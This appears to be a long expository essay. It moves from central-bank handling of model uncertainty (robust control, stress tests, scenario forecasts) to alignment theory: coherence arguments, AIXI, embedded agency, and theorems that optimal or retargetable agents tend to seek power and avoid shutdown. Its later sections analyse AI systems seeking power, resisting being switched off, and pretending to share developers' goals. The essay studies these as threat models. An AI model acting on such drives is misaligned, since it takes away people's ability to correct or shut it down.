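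A figure of 73% is not believable, because it would mean more than 40 crises in 60 years of records, where the model predicts about one. Hansen and Sargent recommend setting T so that the available data could not easily rule out the opponent's model. By that standard T should be much higher here, but there is still a case for B. The two policies score equally when T is about 142, and at that value the opponent raises the chance of a crisis under A only to 2.8%. Sixty years of data cannot distinguish 2.8% from 2%, so even mild and reasonable distrust of the model is enough to justify B.

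But if the model gives a crisis no chance, A scores 1 and B scores 2, and A wins however small T is, because the opponent can raise a small probability but not a zero one. With T at 10, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is enough for B to win. *Robust Estimation and Control under Commitment* (Hansen and Sargent, 2010) considers only alternatives near the original model, with nearness measured by entropy, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same events. By this measure, a model that allows something the original rules out is infinitely far away. Robust control would therefore have helped a central bank whose 2006 model understated the risk of a bank run, but not one whose model had no banks.

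Hansen and Sargent have since tried to widen the method. *Risk ambiguity and misspecification* separates doubt about which model in a family is right from the suspicion that all of them are wrong. A policymaker could then include a model with bank runs in the family, but someone would still have to think of it.

Distrusting a model does not always mean acting cautiously, either. In 2002 Marc Giannoni studied a central bank that prepares for the worst case in a small New Keynesian model whose parameters it does not know. He found that the bank should generally respond more strongly to inflation and output, whereas Dück and Verona recommend a weaker response. Preparing for the worst version of one model and doing well on average across many models are different aims, so a central bank that wants to be "robust" still has to choose between them.

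### Stress tests for banks

Regulators can also examine the effects of a particular disaster without estimating how likely it is, so they can test events that their usual models rule out. In a stress test, they describe a severe recession, estimate how much each bank would lose on its loans and investments, and check whether it would have enough capital left.

Banks and regulators ran such stress tests before 2008, sometimes badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the giant American mortgage companies, passed the test their regulator required almost until the government took them over in September 2008. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the regulator had not updated its model as new mortgage data came in, and that its house-price scenario was too mild.

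Stress testing became famous in the spring of 2009, when American regulators examined the 19 largest banking groups, whose shares had collapsed because investors could not tell which were insolvent. The regulators estimated that a worse-than-expected recession could cost the banks about $600 billion over two years, published the results for each bank, and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. The government promised to provide the capital if private investors would not. The scenario was hardly extreme, since it assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and the actual figure was 9.3%.

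The Fed has since made the test annual and uses it to decide how much capital each large bank needs. Roughly, if a bank's capital would fall by 4% of its risk-weighted assets in the scenario, the bank must hold that much on top of the basic minimum. The 2026 test covered 32 banks, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). In its scenario, unemployment rose by nearly 5.5 points to 10%, house prices fell by about 30%, and commercial property prices fell by 39%.

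For years the Fed kept parts of its stress test models secret, and banks complained that they could not see why they had to hold so much capital. In *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the Fed proposed letting the public comment on the models and scenarios. In February 2026 it announced that it would leave banks' stress capital buffers unchanged until 2027, when it could recalculate them with models that took the comments into account (Federal Reserve, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said waiting would let the Fed correct deficiencies in the models.

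Outsiders may well find mistakes that the Fed's staff have missed. But a bank that knows exactly how the Fed calculates losses can buy the assets that the model treats too leniently. This is the Lucas critique again, because the model's estimates come from data on banks that could not see it, and publishing it gives them a reason to behave differently. If many banks buy the same assets, a fault in the model becomes a weakness of the whole banking system. The Fed itself had given such reasons for secrecy in earlier years. Fannie and Freddie's regulator had published its model in full.

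A stress test also covers only the disaster its designers chose. The Fed's main scenario for 2022 combined a deep recession with short-term interest rates close to zero. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 because rates had risen. The Fed had not yet begun to test that bank, but a test with the 2022 scenario would have missed the danger.

### Publishing scenarios instead of one forecast

Central banks have recently begun using scenarios to set interest rates too. The Fed's staff had long prepared alternative simulations for policymakers, but the public saw them only years later. The Bank of England had published one central forecast inside a fan chart, whose widening bands show the range of likely outcomes. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Bank badly underestimated inflation. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* suggests that the Bank had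 trusted too much in the doctrine of anchored inflation expectations, whose basis Blanchard had questioned in 2008.

The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting, and his report, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), made 12 recommendations. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he wanted the Bank to abolish its fan charts, which he thought had "weak conceptual foundations", give its central forecast less prominence, and regularly publish alternative scenarios. The old forecast combined the staff's projections with the views of the committee that sets interest rates, and Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* notes that the result may have been a forecast nobody believed.

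The Bank accepted all 12 recommendations but introduced the changes gradually. Reuters' *Bank of England to explain rates decisions in more detail from November* (2025) reported that the Bank's quarterly report would have a new section on risks and scenarios. Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, called the reforms a "wicked problem" in *Evolving UK monetary policy in an evolving world*, meaning one that people can make progress on but never completely solve.

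The Bank faced a harder test in 2026, when war with Iran pushed up oil and gas prices. In April it replaced its single forecast with three scenarios. In the mildest, according to Reuters (2026), energy prices followed the path that futures markets implied, households cut spending sharply, and inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% at the end of the year. Inflation was higher in the other two. The Bank kept its interest rate at 3.75%, according to its April *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026). The committee worried most about second-round effects, in which workers seek higher wages and firms raise other prices in response to expensive energy.

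The scenarios let committee members say in advance what would change their minds. According to investingLive (2026), Swati Dhingra thought in May that the Bank could probably avoid raising rates in the middle scenario, while Sarah Breeden said it would have to move quickly if a long conflict caused pronounced second-round effects. Under the old system, the public would have had to guess these conditions from a single line on a chart.

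But the Bank gave no probabilities, the BBC (2026) reported, although its governor, Andrew Bailey, said he put more weight on the middle scenario. Michael Brown, an analyst at the broker Pepperstone, complained in *April 2026 BoE Review* (Brown, 2026) that the scenarios were too far apart to provide any signal, and he had a point. Suppose raising rates now does 2 units of harm to the economy if second-round effects never appear, waiting does 6 if they do, and the right choice does none. Raising is better if the chance of second-round effects is above one in four. Scenarios can help the committee estimate the harm from each mistake, but it still has to judge whether the chance is above one in four.

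By November energy prices had risen further. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* put inflation at 3.5% in September and forecast that it would reach about 5% by the middle of 2027, well above the mildest scenario. All nine committee members voted to raise the rate, eight to 4% and one to 4.25%. The Bank still saw limited evidence of second-round effects, so it is too early to say whether waiting since April was a mistake.

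### Which of these methods lead to better decisions?

The 2009 stress test has the best evidence behind it. Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, economists at the New York Fed, studied how bank shares moved when the results came out. They found that investors had already largely worked out which banks were short of capital but learned from the test how large the shortfalls were. Most of those banks then raised the money privately.

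The test was only one of several rescue measures, though, and similar tests in Europe went much worse. Ireland's two largest banks passed one in July 2010, and by November the country needed an international bailout, mostly because of its banks. The American regulators had published larger loss estimates and had government money ready for any bank that fell short. The promise of capital may have done as much to restore confidence as the estimates did.

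The evidence for rules that work across many models comes from the models themselves. No central bank has followed one of these rules closely enough for economists to judge the results. Averaging models tends to improve forecasts, which is some reason to expect it to improve policy too. Robust control has even less of a track record, and central banks have mostly left it to their research departments. Its advantage is that it makes a policymaker put a number on how much she distrusts the model, as the choice between A and B did, so others can dispute that number.

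Using different models for different jobs is sensible, but it did not prevent the errors of 2021. Wren-Lewis thought the Bank of England's analysis was poorer because the Bank, unusually, had no policy model of the kind he favours. The Fed had such a model, FRB/US, and still underestimated inflation.

Scenarios are the hardest to assess because an institution that publishes enough of them can usually point to one that resembled what happened. This may make its forecasting look better without improving its decisions. A fairer test is whether the scenarios changed what policymakers did, and how quickly. Statements like Dhingra's and Breeden's help because they link a decision to conditions that outsiders can check later.

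## What do alignment theory's idealized agents assume, and why use them?

Alignment theorists have far fewer models to choose from than a central bank does when it distrusts its main one. Much formal work in alignment concerns a single kind of agent, the expected-utility maximizer. AIXI, the best-known unbounded optimizer, is a version of this agent that treats reward as utility.

### Four axioms and a theorem

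Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. They showed that a theorist can summarise an agent's preferences in numbers if they satisfy a few conditions, which textbooks now usually present as four axioms.

Completeness means the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, and refuse when that chance is large enough. Independence means the agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what they have in common. If it prefers A to B, it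 also prefers a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, as long as the other 90% is the same in both.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the preferences violate any axiom, no such numbers exist.

A theorist works out an agent's utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple and pineapple to mushroom. The theorist assigns onion a utility of 1 and mushroom 0, then offers the agent a choice between pineapple for certain and a lottery between onion and mushroom. The theorist raises the chance of onion until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent at 70%, pineapple has a utility of 0.7. The theorist can then predict untested choices. For example, an even chance of pineapple or mushroom has an expected utility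 of 0.35, so the agent should prefer a lottery with a 40% chance of onion and a 60% chance of mushroom.

The theorem does not require the agent to calculate anything, and it places no limit on what the agent may want. It takes the probabilities as given, though the statistician Leonard Savage later derived those from preferences too. The theorem is not evidence that any real agent satisfies the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out a pattern of choices that violates independence. Many people would rather have $1 million for certain than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices compare an 11% chance of $1 million with a 10% chance of $5 million. They differ only in the remaining 89%, where both options pay $1 million in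 the first choice and nothing in the second. Under independence, an outcome that both options share should not affect which one a person prefers.

Developers might deliberately make an AI system satisfy such axioms. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains that if training could remove every violation, a model's choices would be consistent even though nobody had specified its utility function. The developers would still have to find out what the model was pursuing.

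### Utility in today's training methods

Developers already rely on the theorem in a looser way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model. Developers fit a second model that gives every answer a single score, called its reward, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, the utility theorem justifies using a single score, but essentially none of its conditions hold for the people making the comparisons. Their preferences drift, depend on how someone frames the question, and are sometimes circular when the question is complex, so that a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The single score also has to represent several qualities at once.

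The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores dates from 1952:

chance that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards. An advantage of one point means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and an advantage of two points means 88%. Suppose that a third of the raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The best-fitting rewards are all equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance of either answer being preferred in every pair. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each rater ranks the answers consistently, and a single score per answer cannot represent that cycle.

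In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. By their count, 87% use utility maximization, implicitly or explicitly, as part of their technical framework. To find the papers, they began with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems with human preferences, and searched the papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them for work on value alignment. They sorted the 576 results by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. Two co-authors read each remaining paper and answered a list of questions about it. Readers agreed on the utility maximization question about 84% of the time.

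The share is probably lower in alignment research as a whole. The sample grew out of papers on learning from human preferences. Such methods usually maximize a score by design, so Smart and colleagues did not find the result surprising. The count also describes how researchers train systems, and a researcher can use a procedure that maximizes reward without expecting the trained network to maximize anything once it is in use.

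### Three cents poorer

Theorists who do expect advanced AI to satisfy the axioms usually argue from what happens to agents that don't. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on alignment theory. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Suppose she has a mushroom pizza and will pay a cent to swap any pizza for one she prefers. She pays one cent for pineapple, another to swap that for onion, and a third to swap back to mushroom. She ends up with the pizza she started with and three cents less, and would willingly repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

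Someone with circular preferences can lose money even if nobody is trying to cheat her. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from Steve Omohundro, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxi rides between them.

Inconsistent beliefs are costly too. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain will pay up to 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and the same for a bet that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If it buys both at that price, it spends $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

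According to the coherence argument, which generalizes from such cases, sufficiently advanced AI will avoid dominated choices and so will act like an expected-utility maximizer. Its proponents usually add that such an agent will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

### Any behaviour fits some utility function

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected to that last addition in 2018. A robot that does nothing but twitch perfectly maximizes expected utility if we assign a utility of 1 to the history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The robot has no plans and no use for money, and nobody can exploit it. The same method can make the pizza eater's choices consistent. She may want pineapple at noon, onion a minute later and mushroom a minute after that, in which case she got what she wanted for her three cents.

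If utility can depend on the whole history, the conclusion that an AI will maximize some utility function rules out no behavior. The alarming predictions need a further assumption, that the agent has goals about how certain things in the world turn out. Shah noted that Omohundro starts by assuming the AI has goals when he argues that it will have drives such as self-protection. Shah did not conclude that AI is safe. He has since written that developers will probably build goal-directed systems, but he bases this on his expectations about developers, not on a theorem.

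*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but replies that he missed an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make a connection is to restrict what utility can depend on. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proved *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* for agents that care only about the state of the world at some final time. For example, such an agent might be a robot that can move between any two rooms of a house but always stays where it is. If it is maximizing utility, then staying in the kitchen when it could have gone to the hall means that it values the kitchen at least as much as the hall. Staying in the hall means the reverse. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so the robot's behaviour is optimal only if it values all rooms equally, in which case any behaviour would be optimal. A utility maximizer of this kind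 that prefers some rooms to others therefore can't always stay where it is.

Other replies make a weaker claim. Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments still give some reason to expect advanced AI to pursue goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concedes that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but expects some pressure towards coherence.

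The debate resumed under Shah's post in 2025 and 2026. Yudkowsky wrote that Shah had missed how the argument works. In his account, developers train AI systems in environments that score them on later outcomes, and strategies that keep returning to where they started score worse. He thought natural selection had shaped animals in much the same way, so they mostly act as if they could rank what they want.

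Another participant thought this was a reasonable argument but wanted to separate its two parts. The first is a prediction that developers will keep training systems on long tasks, so the systems will come to care about outcomes. The second is that an agent that cares about outcomes and is very good at bringing them about will act like a utility maximizer. Only the second is a coherence argument in the usual sense, and it is useless without the first. For example, teenagers in a classroom stock market game who only want the prices to show funny numbers will pass up easy profits. Someone replied that these pupils would soon run out of money and leave the market to classmates who trade consistently.

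That reply, like Friedman's point about unprofitable firms, depends on how severely the environment penalises mistakes. Training on software that must pass a test probably penalises aimless behaviour more than training on pleasant conversation does. By this stage the two sides were arguing mostly about what training does to AI systems, which further theorems about preferences cannot settle.

### The missing theorem

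The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in 2023. He argued that no theorem supports the first step of the coherence argument, that agents are liable to make dominated choices unless they act like expected-utility maximizers. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated choices. The results about inconsistent betting are, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The closest match is the complete class theorem, under which a policy avoids domination only if it maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But that theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

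Completeness is a stronger condition than it looks. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who has no preference between them may still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. If she had been indifferent, she would now prefer the egg with the dollar. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes a rule that the agent never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She has turned down the egg with a dollar, so she refuses the egg without it and keeps the album. Keeping the album doesn't go against her preferences, because she never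 preferred the egg to it. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump of this type if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can reason backwards from the last one.

Yudkowsky answered that he would swap the incomparable goods in whichever direction completed the pump, but that does not address the rule. Other critics had better replies. One pointed out that an agent following the rule fills in the gaps in its preferences as it chooses, so it behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and stuck to it. Another argued that if chance determines which trades come up, the agent has to fill the gaps in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley responded that bad luck can also leave an agent with complete preferences worse off than it might have been. He cares partly because he hopes developers can use such gaps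 to build agents that let people switch them off.

Wentworth, who thinks Thornley's arguments are not quite right, agreed in 2024 that none of the classic theorems starts from the premise that an agent is powerful. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, which is the most anyone could expect of a real system. Another researcher then sketched one. If an agent can mix its options, and no alternative beats its choice by more than a small margin in every possible world, then for some set of probabilities over those worlds, its choice is within that margin of the highest expected utility. This is reassuring for the idealization because the result still holds approximately when an agent falls slightly short of coherence, but the theorem assumes the utility function rather than deriving it.

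### How much consistency is worth paying for?

Adam Bales, another philosopher, examined the whole coherence argument and concluded that it fails, though weaker versions may succeed. One problem is that nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity. Suppose an agent regards some outcome as so bad that it would pay a cent to avoid any risk of it, whether one in ten or one in a trillion. That may be unwise, but the cent buys a lower risk, so the agent has not made a dominated choice.

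Bales also doubts that competition would make AI systems fully consistent. Companies operate in competitive markets, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like those in the raters' preferences. Democracies may pay for a policy under one government and pay again to reverse it under the next. These institutions survive, presumably because the losses are small or the benefits are larger. Satisfying the axioms also gives an agent little protection against exploitation. Fraudsters exploit people by lying to them, and shrewd investors by knowing more than the people they trade with, and both methods work on someone with consistent preferences.

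Consistency also has drawbacks. If an agent describes the world in enough detail, no machine could do the computation needed to find the choice with the highest expected utility. The agent can use a cruder description or an approximation, but then it loses detail or accuracy. Developers might improve a system more by teaching it about finance than by removing its last few inconsistencies.

Bales thinks a weaker argument might stand, namely that pressure to be competent pushes AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often. This argument lacks the certainty of a proof, but researchers can test it by measuring how consistent actual AI systems' choices are. Because any behaviour fits some utility function, a theorist also has to defend assumptions about the system's likely preferences. Bales recommends using several kinds of model side by side, much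 as Blanchard did for macroeconomics.

### AIXI

An expected-utility maximizer needs beliefs, and the axioms do not determine what it should believe before it has seen any evidence. Marcus Hutter filled this gap in 2000 with AIXI, an agent that sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards in return. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each one a starting weight:

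weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more. As observations arrive, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else. It then finds the plan with the highest expected total reward, using the weights of the remaining programs, and takes the first action in that plan. It repeats this process after each new observation.

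Suppose only two programs still fit what AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one has four times the weight, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. Button A gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Button B gives nothing under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one. If AIXI has one press left, it presses A, because A's expected reward is 1 and B's is only 0.6. With ten presses left, pressing A every time would earn 10. But one press of B reveals which program is right. There is an 80% chance that B gives nothing and AIXI earns 9 by pressing A from then on, and a 20% chance that it earns 30 by sticking with B. The average is 13.2, so AIXI tries B first, even though nobody programmed it to explore.

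*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". The paper adds that, in pursuing reward, AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. To use a program's predictions, AIXI needs the program's next output, but some programs run forever without producing any more output. If a program has produced nothing for a billion steps, its next output may come one step later or never, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can always determine which. A computer could approximate AIXI by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but it could not in general determine how close the approximation was.

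Theorists must also decide how to interpret the silent programs, a seemingly technical choice that can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a 50% chance that the environment goes silent forever. The agent counts the first reward at half its value, the second at a quarter, and so on. If silence means death, with no further reward, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth only 2/3. A theorist could instead treat the silence as a defect in the program and rescale the probabilities so that another observation always arrives. The risky action is then worth 2, and the agent takes it every time. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that silence generally means death. Any claim that such an agent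 would protect its own existence therefore needs the kind of check that Kuorikoski and colleagues recommend for tractability assumptions.

### Agents inside their world

Even if someone could run AIXI, it would be an agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI explain what this leaves out by imagining two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of it in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is part of the world she wants to change, is much smaller than it, and is made of the same material as everything else in it. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but nobody has an equally good model of Emmy.

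Emmy is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete description of it, and the truth is not among the possibilities she considers. This is misspecification, and it removes many of the guarantees theorists have proved for ideal reasoners. AIXI does well in any environment a program can simulate, but no program can simulate AIXI itself, so the environments it considers do not include a world that contains it.

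Being part of the world makes even an easy choice hard to formalize. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own program. It decides by searching for proofs about what would follow from each action. If it found a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", it would take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true. So would the second, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent did not take the $10. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, it can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, it finds that proof and takes the $5.

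People don't reason like this, and no engineer would build a shopping assistant that did. But the example shows that "choose the action with the best consequences" is an incomplete instruction for an agent that can predict its own choice. Alexei doesn't have this problem, because the game contains no facts about what he will do.

Emmy can also alter herself or build a more intelligent successor. She needs a reason to trust that the new version will keep her goals, even though she cannot predict everything it will do. She is also made of parts, which can work against her. If she wants to save the world and sets up a subsystem just to raise money, it may propose plans that make a lot of money but destroy the world. AIXI cannot represent any of this, but Demski and Garrabrant still find it useful because it shows the kind of understanding they would like to have of Emmy.

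### Why start from unlimited computation?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI knew that nobody could build such agents. They defended using them by arguing that a researcher who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it, and faster computers will not help. *Unbounded analysis* uses computer chess as its central example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess by searching every possible sequence of legal moves. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon estimated that a machine checking a million variations a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

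He then replaced the impossible parts with steps a real machine could carry out, looking a few moves ahead and giving each position a rough score based on the pieces left and where they stood. Chess programs followed this plan for decades, including the one that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Shannon's assumption of unlimited computation was therefore the kind of removable idealization that McMullin trusted.

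A sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue about the theory behind AIXI points out that a computer with unlimited power could sort a list by trying every possible order. Twenty items have about 2.4 billion billion orders, while ordinary sorting methods need fewer than 100 comparisons and, unlike practical chess programs, look nothing like the exhaustive method. So an unbounded solution shows what would count as success, but it may not lead to a practical method.

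Another worry is that a theorist who assumes impossible machines will end up proving paradoxes. One answer is to allow only idealizations that ordinary computers could approximate arbitrarily closely, given enough power. But unlimited computation can also remove the difficulty the theorist wants to study. An agent with unlimited computing power could simulate its successor and see everything it would do, whereas people who build an AI system more capable than themselves cannot. MIRI's researchers therefore required that even in an unbounded solution, an agent must trust a successor without being able to predict its every action.

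Chess is also a favourable example because its rules are complete and the player is outside the game, so Shannon had to remove only the assumption of unlimited computation. But a program that plays a game still runs on a physical computer, and this can affect the result. In one experiment, researchers evolved programs to play noughts and crosses on a board of unlimited size. One program began to win by placing its marks so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed.

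## Which results survive when the assumptions change?

Alignment theorists can change one assumption in a proof at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows, much as economists tried one interest-rate rule in several models. Theorists have done this for proofs about instrumental convergence and about when a machine would let people switch it off. Nobody can yet test these results by building AI systems far more capable than today's, the way later programmers could test Claude Shannon's idealized chess player by building realistic ones.

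Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 listed things that would help an agent achieve almost any goal, such as staying in existence, keeping its goals and acquiring resources. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrated the need to stay in existence by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Sceptics answered that the argument relied on projecting human instincts onto machines.

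### Two outcomes against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines whether the idea depends on such instincts. It studies agents in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which the agent's action determines which state comes next, or the chances of each. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

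In a small example, an agent can go left to state A and stay there for good, or go right into a corridor and then settle in either B or C. Suppose we know nothing about its goals, so all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely. A comes first in two of them and B or C in the other four, so if the agent cares about the long run, going right is best two times in three. If A is shutdown, and B and C are things the agent could do if it kept running, most rankings favour avoiding shutdown. With 999 states on the right instead of two, 99.9% of rankings do.

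The theorem doesn't require the rankings to be equally likely. If a reward function makes A the best state, swapping the rewards of A and B makes B the best. Every reward function that favours going left therefore has a partner that favours going right, and the ones that make C the best also favour going right. So if we assign any set of rewards to the states in every possible order, going right is optimal at least as often as going left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. In Pac-Man, letting a ghost catch you leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leads to thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's score.

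Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the reward it could expect from then on, averaged over the goals it might have. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, this average is 1/2 for an agent stuck in A and 2/3 for one that can choose the better of B and C, so going right is power-seeking in this sense.

The most widely applicable version of the proof covers agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about its next step compares A with the corridor, and goes right only half the time. The proof also requires the larger set of outcomes to contain a matching copy of the smaller one, and irregular chance events can prevent this match. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to hold for imperfect agents too, but proved them only for optimal ones.

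### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. An agent is retargetable if changing some setting, such as its goal, redirects it from one outcome to others. In one example, a procedure reads a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It doesn't optimize anything, but five of its six settings lead to B. A procedure that always picks A is not retargetable, so the paper's theorem does not cover it.

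In the small case, dropping optimality does not change the result. An agent that seeks the worst of the three outcomes also goes right two times in three, and so does one that picks an outcome at random. Optimality was therefore what Kuorikoski and colleagues call a tractability assumption. The result holds without optimality because it depends on how many outcomes lie on each side and has little to do with intelligence.

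Alex Turner, who was lead author on both papers, later came to doubt that much can be learned about trained systems from such counts. In Turner (2024), *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he said the papers were about "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on them. He mainly criticized a different counting argument, according to which training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to share their developers' goals, because more such systems are possible than honest ones.

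Turner repeats an example from other critics of this argument, in which a neural network learned to add four-digit numbers after training on only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that gives the right answer for those 992 pairs gives the wrong answer for most of the rest, so a counting argument implies that the network would fail on new sums. It succeeded because training does not choose at random among all the functions that fit the data.

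This is a good reason not to treat "two times in three" as a forecast. It doesn't refute the theorems, which describe what follows from a range of goals, not how training selects among them. Turner also rejects an assumption behind the first paper, that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to get reward. He argues that in the methods developers use, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. When the second paper came out, he still thought its results were informative about systems that choose actions for the sake of some outcome, such as how many diamonds they end up with.

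### Goals that developers influence

Developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. Suppose training makes A the agent's favourite outcome 90% of the time, and B and C 5% of the time each, so the agent goes right only 10% of the time. The theorem still holds, because there are three ways to assign these odds to the three outcomes, and in two of them the agent goes right 95% of the time. But this is little help to developers who want to know what the agent they trained will do.

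In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that goals might be random and imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are completely unknown. He finds that she would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping her desires as they are, and making choices that give her more choices later.

A simple example reproduces the first bias. Suppose Sia can choose A, B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value she places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is her best option 29% of the time, compared with 35% each for A and B, because its value is the average of two random numbers, which is rarely very high.

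Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources. He accepts that many of these things would be useful to have, but argues that pursuing them may still not be rational. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring resources first would delay the milk.

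In the small case, if the values of A, B and C are random numbers between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.2 for going right reduces the share of goals that favour going right from 67% to 47%. With the same penalty but a hundred outcomes on the right instead of two, the share would still be 79%. So the conclusion survives a moderate penalty only if going right keeps many more options open than going left.

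Some readers objected that Gallow's method of comparing one act with another can hide convergence. In the small case, the agent, Sia, has three plans: go left, go right and settle in B, or go right and settle in C. Each plan is as likely to be better than another as to be worse, but there is a two-in-three chance that the best plan begins with going right. Most of the best long plans might likewise begin with developing technology, even if no single plan is more likely than the others to be best. Gallow answered that it matters whether Sia sticks to a plan she made at the start or chooses afresh at each step. He said he was not at all confident about what random desires would lead to in the decision his critic had described.

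The objection seems right about the method, and Gallow already concedes part of it with the third bias. But a defender of convergence still has to show that surviving or gathering resources leads to more outcomes in the decisions AI systems will actually face. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the second bias too, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

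### Different definitions of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the reward functions and lets an agent's utility depend on the final outcome in any way, but still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. He defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about.

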